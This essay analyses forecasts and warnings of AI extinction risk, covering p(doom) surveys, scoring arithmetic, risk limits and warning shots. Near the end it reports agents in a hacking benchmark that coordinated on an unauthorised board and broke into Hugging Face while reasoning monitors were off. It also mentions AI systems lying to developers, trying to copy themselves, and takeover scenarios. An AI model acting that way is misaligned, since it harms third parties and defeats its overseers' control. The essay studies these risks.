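Estimates of the chance of extinction vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor found in the participants' explanations the same kind of speculation that other people offer, for instance that an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. They don't think a good record of forecasting other things makes these estimates more credible, just as a record of predicting elections well would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year.

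Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a state to limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A tipster doesn't have to explain a racing tip, because people can ignore it, but people have to obey laws, so a government has to justify them. If it stops companies from releasing models that anyone can download, it has to justify that loss to everyone who would have benefited, and a forecaster's guess is not enough to do so.

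The same principle counts against people who impose risks on others. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks extinction forecasts vary so much because "we are clueless". But she also points out, in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that the people who bear most of the risk from AI don't make the decisions. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. A government that lets AI companies continue therefore owes the public an explanation too.

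Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay at their blog, formerly AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. Their argument about uncertainty weakens one reason for restrictions, but it gives no reason to think that restrictions would do harm.

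### How long a track record would have to be

Narayanan and Kapoor add that scores can't reveal who is good at judging rare events. Suppose that each of a long series of independent events has a true chance of 1%. One forecaster always says 1%, and another always says 0.1%. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by

(0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081

per question. Luck matters far more than this on any single question. When the event doesn't happen, the 0.1% forecaster does better by 0.000099, and when it does, worse by 0.0179. The 1% forecaster therefore comes out ahead only if more than 0.55% of the events happen. It takes about 1,200 questions for the chance of that to reach 95%.

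Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at a much larger number, about a trillion. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true chance of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters get different questions, so chance differences between their questions outweigh the difference in skill. Narayanan and Kapoor also spread the true chances evenly between 0 and 100%, so only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. If both forecasters answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that 100,000 would be enough, including about 1,000 on rare events.

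Gross overestimates are easier to detect. A forecaster might give a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, none of which then happens. If 1% were right for each event, the chance of that result would be only 5%. A well-funded tournament could ask several hundred questions about coups, dam failures and bank collapses. But good scores on those questions would not show that a forecaster understands the risk of extinction from AI, so the lack of a reference class for that risk is a more serious problem than the number of questions needed.

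### Whether officials can do without a number

A government that decides against regulating AI has also estimated the risk, if only implicitly. Hickman (2024) points out in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor make such an estimate themselves when they recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would reduce the probability p of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. The rule's expected benefit is p × 0.1 × $1 trillion, so an official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if p were below 1%. This is a good argument against keeping probabilities out of policy altogether, but it doesn't help officials choose between estimates of 0.1% and 10%.

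Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* suggests that people can avoid even an unstated probability estimate by proposing several options, criticising them, and choosing the one that best withstands the criticism. However, one obvious criticism of an expensive precaution is that the danger is too unlikely to justify it, and they can't answer that without some idea of how unlikely the danger is.

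Scott Alexander defended probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He argues that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and that a space agency might act differently on each. He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. The right probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes someone has randomly labelled heads and tails. In his view, people who know little about the risk of human extinction from AI can still give a probability, and they usually start well below 50% because they know that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

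Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander. They accept that probabilities for unique events make sense in principle, and object only that these particular estimates are too poor for governments to use. How much knowledge lies behind a number also matters more to an official than Alexander's coins suggest. A few tosses would reveal a lot about the biased coin but nothing new about the fair one, so waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only for the biased coin.

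In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends showing experts' ignorance openly by reporting two quantities, belief and plausibility. If an expert thinks that 2% of the evidence by weight supports a catastrophe, 60% supports there being none, and 38% supports neither, then the belief in a catastrophe is 2% and its plausibility is 40%, the sum of the 2% and the 38%. A government would learn from this range that the experts know very little, which a single estimate of 10% would hide, but it would still have to decide how much to spend on a danger somewhere between 2% and 40%.

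Numbers are also easier to revise and compare than words. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites its question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The forecast rose from 34% on 15 December 2021 to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. During those weeks, news articles said Russia probably or definitely wouldn't invade, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for using numbers on a question that resolves within months. But people can interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

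Another of Hickman's examples contains a mistake that inadvertently supports her point. She imagines that one person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given the attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%. But a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it is one in 100,000, ten times the first person's original estimate. To be consistent, that person can't go above one in 10,000 after the attack. The error can be found only because both people gave numbers instead of just saying they would be more worried.

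In the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host accuses Kapoor and Narayanan of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which people start from a rough probability and revise it as evidence arrives. But revision makes people's estimates converge only if the evidence favours one view over the other. As the discussion of *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* points out, a theory of doom and a theory of safety may predict exactly the same events up to the present. Bayes' theorem then multiplies everyone's odds by one, so people who started at 0.1% and 10% will stay there however many of those events they observe.

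### What small disasters can reveal about large ones

Tim Harford, a columnist for the Financial Times, is sceptical of p(doom) but sees an advantage in the Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasts, because they also cover smaller losses that people can observe. This is the best reply to the complaint that nobody can demonstrate skill at such forecasts. A record of being right about AI disasters with fifty deaths, and later about those with a thousand, is more relevant than a good record on elections. Karger and colleagues would also train forecasters in simulated worlds, where they could practise judging chances below 1%.

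Extrapolating from small disasters to the largest ones is much harder. Suppose the frequency of events with at least s deaths falls in proportion to s^−α, a pattern that fits some natural hazards, and that AI disasters with at least 50 deaths happen once a year. A global catastrophe with 800 million deaths, 16 million times as many, would happen about once in 145 years if α is 0.3, once in 4,000 years if α is 0.5, and once in 110,000 years if α is 0.7. After 25 of the smaller disasters, a researcher who estimated α at 0.5 would still have a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

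Even that range depends on the assumption that small and large disasters follow the same pattern. The same physics applies to asteroids of every size, but a software error that causes fifty deaths might have little in common with a loss of control. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that an estimate of extinction risk based on deaths from today's AI would probably be very low, because it would reflect today's technology rather than the later technology people are worried about. A good record of forecasting smaller harms is therefore a reason to trust a forecaster about harms of that size, and perhaps about slightly larger ones.

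### What a single number leaves out

Harford's main complaint is that these probabilities don't help officials choose what to do. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the company had not thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, an official who somehow knew that the risk from AI was exactly 4% would have no idea whether to protect power grids, restrict biological data or inspect AI companies. Harford wonders whether people exchange p(doom) estimates to start a conversation about such choices or to avoid having one.

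Two longtime researchers of environmental risks argue in the Breakthrough Journal that people should examine how each catastrophe would happen. They criticise a 2025 RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though enough to kill hundreds of millions and perhaps billions. But it thought AI might secretly produce extremely potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads.

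Critics could raise this objection only because RAND had described the steps, and the objection holds whether the true risk is 0.1% or 10%. The example also shows how a focus on extinction can mislead. A reader who sees that RAND "ruled out" nuclear war might forget that a billion deaths would be a good reason to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

### Risk limits when estimates differ tenfold

Other industries use probabilities to decide what is safe enough. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. In aviation, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, and no single fault may cause one, however rare engineers calculate it to be. The second rule protects passengers if the calculation is wrong. Touzet and colleagues want something similar for AI, but developers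 don't understand the inner workings of current systems well enough to give firm guarantees.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out general limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

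LEAP's 2% estimate, spread over the 24 years to 2050, is 1 in 1,200 a year. The event would kill at least a tenth of humanity, so each person's risk of dying in it is at least 1 in 12,000 a year. The table shows how these risks change if the estimate is ten times lower or higher. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year.

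| Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | One person's risk of death per year | British limit for the public | Value of removing a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 in 120,000 | Reduce if practicable | $20 billion |
| 2% | 1 in 12,000 | Reduce if practicable | $200 billion |
| 20% | 1 in 1,200 | Intolerable | $2 trillion |

The first two estimates lead to the same duty even though they differ by a factor of ten. But the 2% estimate is close to the limit. If a typical catastrophe killed 15% of people instead of 10%, the risk would be 1 in 8,000, which is intolerable. The result also depends on which limit is used. The Health and Safety Executive sets a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people or more at one major industrial site. The 2% estimate implies a higher frequency than that for an event that kills 800 million. Nobody has agreed which limit should apply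 to AI, and better forecasts wouldn't settle that.

In a comment below Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that a 1% chance that technology humanity might not survive will arrive within a decade is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. Both are right about cheap measures. A $5 billion testing programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth its cost at every probability in the table. A pause in AI development that cost $1 trillion and had the same effect would be worth it only at 20%. Averaging the three estimates doesn't resolve the disagreement, because nine-tenths of the 7.4% average comes from the highest one. The case for the most expensive policies therefore depends on the most disputed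 estimate, so the argument about legitimacy is strongest for those policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. Englander replies that such policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. A government could meet both conditions by funding cyber defence now, since criminals attack hospitals with or without advanced AI, and by preparing stronger measures in case evidence of serious risk grows.

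AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* accepts cost-benefit calculations for pandemics. It cites a 2019 warning about a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy, or more than $4 trillion. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries $1–2 per person a year, or at most about $15 billion worldwide. If it prevented half of the economic loss, it would pay for itself as long as such a pandemic came more often than about once in 150 years, even without counting lives saved. The 1918 influenza killed at least that many people, so estimates can start from a past case, and experts can disagree a good deal about the frequency and still support the spending.

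This kind of calculation stops being useful if someone treats extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then justify stopping AI development, regardless of how accurate the forecasts were. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs every other consideration.

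### Which uses survive

An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor changes neither their order nor their ratios. If LEAP's estimates of 1% under slow AI progress and 5% under rapid progress are both ten times too high, rapid progress is still five times as dangerous. But the difference falls from 4 percentage points to 0.4, so slowing down would reduce the risk by only a tenth as much. If forecasters understand slow progress better than rapid progress, the errors may differ and the comparison may be wrong too.

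Changes in estimates over time are useful when the same people answer the same question. If a panel's estimate doubles in a year, officials should find out what its members learned, even if they trust neither estimate.

Surveys can also show that experts are worried. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites the AI Impacts survey to rebut the claim that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. Most of the researchers surveyed were academics with no company affiliation, and over half gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore such surveys. That is good advice for estimating the size of the risk, but Alexander's argument depends only on the researchers being sincere.

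A single estimate of p(doom) is too weak to justify a trillion-dollar pause or to certify that AI meets a numerical safety limit. A low estimate is also a poor reason to do nothing, because forecasters may expect governments to act. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone were certain a mission would deflect it, the forecast chance of disaster would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission because of that forecast would cause the disaster.

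## Warnings about a single catastrophic event

Some of the people most worried about AI warn that one decisive catastrophe will follow if anyone builds a certain kind of machine. They don't give governments a probability, and they predict no smaller, earlier event that others could use to check the warning. These warnings reached a very large audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but Asterisk's *More Was Possible* traces the argument to white papers, mailing lists and blogs written mostly between 2005 and 2008.

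### Why there may be no signal to wait for

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which argues against putting off safety research until AGI is clearly close. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough, and students who sat with two deliberately calm actors responded only 10% of the time. People were looking at one another for a sign that it was acceptable to worry, and a fire alarm gives them that sign. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody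 looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no such alarm, because even the people closest to a new technology often can't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he produced one in 1942. Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with current tools. Their work will always feel hard, because companies pay experts to work on problems that a student couldn't solve in a week.

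At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named Winograd schemas, a test of whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The best programs scored 50–60%, and the researcher was confident they would not reach 80–90%. An unexpected breakthrough came a few months later, though the score stayed below 80%.

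Yudkowsky picked stories in which the technology arrived early, so they don't show how often experts are too pessimistic, and many early predictions of human-level AI were too optimistic. But his argument only requires that experts sound equally sure when they are right and when they are wrong.

The essay also predicted how people would behave as AGI approached, and these predictions have a mixed record. Yudkowsky wrote that some scientists would accept that AGI was near only once AI seemed smart in conversation. Many people now think it does, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is. He also expected the heads of major research groups to keep dismissing fears of extinction until the last piece needed for AGI was nearly in place. But by September 2026 several AI chief executives were calling for a slowdown, according to KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), although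 Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia opposed one.

An early reader of the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they practiced fire drills at school. Governments could similarly agree in advance how to respond to a particular AI capability, even if experts still disputed what it meant. Commitments triggered by capability are an attempt to do this.

The other half of the case is that people can't learn from a failure that kills them all. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, claim that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone will die. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, compares AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant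 line, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, by contrast, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence that turned against people would win, so nobody would be left to investigate the failure.

This conclusion holds only if the first AI that tries to take over is strong enough to succeed. If AI systems improve gradually, a weaker one might try and fail, and people could learn from that. A Lawfare review calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to make AI share people's aims, whether an AI with other aims could defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system.

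### What a quiet year proves

Neither of these claims includes a date. Yudkowsky writes that people can sometimes say useful things about the consequences of a development "whenever it happens", but can rarely predict its timing more than a year or two ahead. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that the book treats loss of control as the "easy call", and *Book Review* quotes the book as saying that superintelligence will come "at some point". People who hear such warnings for years may reasonably ask whether each year without a disaster is evidence against the warnings.

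If the danger is already present, years without a catastrophe are evidence for a lower estimate of the risk. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% a year and another puts it at 1%. The chance of ten safe years is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, if the first person is right, and 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, if the second is. Ten safe years are therefore about 2.6 times as likely under the lower estimate, and the odds in favour of the higher estimate fall by that factor.

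| Quiet years | Chance under a 10% yearly hazard | Chance under a 1% yearly hazard | Odds of the higher hazard fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 6.7 |
| 30 | 4% | 74% | 17 |

Someone who initially thought the two hazard rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 28% chance of being correct after ten years without a catastrophe. Smaller rates are even harder to tell apart. If the choice is between 1% and 0.1% a year, ten years without a catastrophe lower the chance that the higher rate is correct only from 50% to 48%.

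The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that quiet years can be evidence about extinction, even though nobody can observe a year in which everyone died. A prisoner whose fifty executioners all miss could not have observed being killed, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

This arithmetic does not apply to a danger that does not exist yet. A person who has never eaten a certain mushroom learns nothing about whether it is poisonous by staying healthy. Similarly, if a warning is about what superintelligence would do, a year without superintelligence is equally likely whether the warning is right or wrong, so it doesn't change the odds that the warning is right. By Asterisk's dates, the basic warning has been around for about twenty years without a catastrophe. If it had been a warning of a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, those years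 would have reduced the odds that it was right by a factor of almost seven.

Building a superintelligence would be a better test. If one person gives a 90% chance that it kills everyone and another gives 10%, survival would shift the odds between them by a factor of nine, more than twenty quiet years do in the table. But the people giving the warning want to prevent that experiment, and if they are right, nobody will be able to record the result. Because the claim is conditional on someone building a superintelligence, it is protected from refutation but also cannot be confirmed. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

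A conditional claim can be well supported even if its condition has never been met. An engineer can say that a bridge will collapse under a 50-tonne lorry before any such lorry has crossed it, because other bridges have collapsed and the strength of steel is well known. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares must base their confidence almost entirely on argument. *Book Review* agrees with most of that argument but concludes only that everyone "probably" dies.

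Years without a catastrophe do provide some evidence about timing. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, also said that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade End*. His figure therefore combines the chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2036 with the chance that it then kills everyone. If he thought the first was 50%, the second would have to be above 20%. A decade without superintelligence would be evidence that the 50% was too high, but it wouldn't change the estimate of how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone once built.

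### Crying wolf

Critics often accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf, since companies keep releasing new models and no catastrophe has followed. To be fair, this charge should rest on predictions whose dates have passed, and some exist. In the early 2000s the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This was more a hope than a warning, but it is a reason to distrust the institute's dates. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That would have been a false alarm, though Newport doesn't name the engineer.

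Other supposed false alarms never predicted a catastrophe by a date that has passed. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction that many AI scientists signed that May gave no date for a disaster. OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it was worried about fake news and similar misuse. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

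People also confuse precautions with predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, a think tank, proposed strict rules for AI models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, a level some published models had already passed. The threshold now looks far too low, but proposing a rule for a model is different from predicting that it will cause a disaster. Proposals like this still make later warnings less credible, because few people remember the distinction.

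Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, thinks people are too afraid of raising false alarms. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she argues that if losing a flock to a wolf is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. People should often warn of events that probably won't happen, so most good warnings will look wrong afterwards.

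Her calculation assumes that the villagers keep coming. If each false alarm made them a twentieth less likely to come the next time, the chance that they came would fall to 36% after twenty false alarms, and the shepherd would do better to save the alarm for more likely attacks. One of her readers suggested that people hate false alarms because they hear alarms all the time.

Grace recognises that "I only said it was possible" could excuse any number of bad warnings. She would like people to collect the predictions of each person or movement and score them as probabilities. If someone issues twenty unrelated warnings and gives each a 5% probability, there is a 36% chance that none will come true, assuming those probabilities are right, so twenty failures would prove little. If the same person had said 50% each time, the chance would be about one in a million. Coxon's warning gives no probability,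 so nobody can score it this way.

A warning with good numbers can also fail to prompt action. The pandemic report of 2019 estimated a death toll, an economic loss and the cost of adequate preparation, and covid-19 appeared within months. According to AI as Normal Technology, governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels had made since the 2009 influenza pandemic. Even after covid-19, they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is mainly because voters reward politicians for relief but not for preparation. If covid-19 had come in 2030, critics could have accused the panels of raising false alarms for a decade, even though a once-a-century pandemic has a 90% chance of not occurring in any given decade.

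### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most single-event warnings describe an AI that takes over quickly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

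She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information start to riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

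In Kasirzadeh's account, the cyberattack might have caused only temporary disruption in a healthier society. An observer looking for one decisive event would blame the attack, and would have dismissed the earlier harms as "ethical" or "social" problems, which people usually keep separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake, because the catastrophe may come about through these smaller harms.

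The accumulative hypothesis also implies that a run of years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk isn't growing. Suppose the yearly chance of collapse starts at 0.1% and grows by half each year as society weakens. The chance of ten safe years is 89%, almost the same as with a constant yearly chance of 1%. But by the eleventh year, the growing chance reaches 5.8%. A government that only counted years without a catastrophe could not tell the two cases apart. It would have to measure the weakening itself, for instance by tracking trust in institutions or the time needed to restore power after a failure.

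To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh suggests central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she recommends that many bodies watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could spread from one bank to others.

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected. This shows that a collapse could spread further than before, but not that it would be permanent. Like any detailed story, hers is also less likely than it may feel, because it has many steps. She doesn't estimate how much damage society could absorb before it reached a tipping point, and without some estimate the monitors would not know when to raise the alarm. Still, they could find out within a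 few years whether the damage was growing, which they could not do with a warning about a purely decisive catastrophe.

### When a warning shot changes policy

A warning shot is a smaller harm or near miss that could alert people to a larger danger. Many people hope that one will persuade governments to act on AI in time. The examples that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss suggest four conditions for this:

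- People survive the event and can see that AI caused it.
- They connect it with the larger danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they should build better AI for defence as fast as possible.
- Someone can find out what went wrong, as NASA did after Apollo 1.
- Someone with power already has a response prepared. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to.

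The fourth condition can also benefit the public. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to regulate medicines had made little progress in the US Congress until 1962, when news spread that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe. Congress passed a strengthened version within months.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI will provide a clear warning shot. They argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any visible disaster would have to come from a weaker system, and people could dismiss it as irrelevant to superintelligence. The harm would also not grow in proportion to ability. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. In tests, AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. People in 2010 expected such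 behaviour to shock the world, but each slightly worse case now seems familiar.

They also cite covid-19. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about accidents in laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, and after the pandemic many scientists thought such an accident was a possible cause. Even so, most of the riskiest experiments were still allowed in August 2025. Scientists never agreed on the cause, so the second condition was only partly met, which weakens the example. But it shows that a disaster can turn a safety question into a political quarrel and make agreement harder.

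### The Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation

Two events in the summer of 2026 showed how differently people respond to an actual incident and to a warning. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's public account calls the episode a "warning shot", according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). During the tests, OpenAI was not running its programs that read the models' written reasoning. They would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

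People inside the industry took notice. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that month asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The wider public mostly missed the hacks, which Narayanan and Kapoor say received only a few headlines, far fewer than Coxon's resignation did two months later. They attribute this to hacks being in the news every day and this one doing no known harm to ordinary people. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem, although many more express concern about AI when asked about it.

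Coxon resigned on 8 September, and his post about leaving received more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 received 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 received about a million in its first two days. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British member of parliament proposed a ban on "out-of-control" AI development.

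Narayanan and Kapoor see this as evidence of a distorted media environment that gives more attention to warnings of extinction than to better-supported dangers such as cyberattacks. They believe that the people who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that their warnings make AI less safe. Coxon's warning spread when earlier ones had not, they argue, because AI safety advocates were frustrated that the hacks had been ignored and were eager to talk to the press, and because the public learned that many executives feared a catastrophe but were still racing to build AI.

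In the more favourable reading in *AI #185*, people had already begun to admit that they thought AI might kill everyone. Coxon's resignation greatly accelerated this "preference cascade" by making it easier for people to say what they already believed. Lichtenberg considers a less favourable explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true.

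Anonymous surveys could help separate these explanations, because a preference cascade changes what people say publicly more than what they believe privately. The latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, had already found widespread worry about extinction among researchers, so many of them had concerns that a cascade could bring into the open. The same may not be true of the public, and opposition to data centres had also made many people more hostile to AI companies by September.

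The size of the audience is little evidence of whether Coxon was right. He left two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, but he could still have been honestly mistaken. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for hardly questioning the basis for the claims and assuming that people who build AI must know best.

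Observers also disagree about what the hack showed. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* concludes that AI companies can't regulate themselves and that only outside rules will slow them down. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. Yudkowsky predicted this kind of dispute over any "smoke".

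In the terms of his essay, the hack was the smoke and the resignation was closer to a fire alarm. The resignation provided less new evidence than the hack about what AI systems can do, but it made worry socially acceptable. It was only a partial alarm, because people still disagreed about how near the danger was and what to do. No one can tell how much of the response was due to the resignation alone, because Coxon also had a senior colleague's public support and an audience that the summer's incidents had prepared. Sharma's warning, seven months earlier, had come before those incidents.

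### What extinction messages do to public concern

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms to society, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

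These results count against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. They don't address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, which is about news coverage and policy. Newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time, so extinction could crowd out cyberattacks there even if every reader worried about both. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to weeks of coverage like that in September 2026.

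*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, many of them about health. The messages had a modest effect on people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the effect was larger when they also told people that they could do something about the danger. If the same is true of AI, a warning of extinction should achieve more when it comes with a specific request, such as support for a particular law. But the finding may not apply to AI, because one voter has much less control over superintelligence than a smoker has over smoking.

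### What each method can be checked against

Single-event warnings, scenarios and forecasts differ in how people can test them and in what they can justify.

| | What people can check | How soon | What action it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-event warning | The argument now, and the outcome only if someone builds the system | Possibly never, because there may be no survivors | Delaying or banning one particular step, and starting safety research early |
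| Scenario | Whether the parts fit together, and whether early signs of it appear | At once for consistency, and over months or years for the signs | Policies that work tolerably well in several futures |
| Forecast | Whether the event happened under criteria fixed in advance | On the stated date, though judging the forecaster's skill takes many forecasts | Spending in proportion to the risk, if the estimates are good enough |

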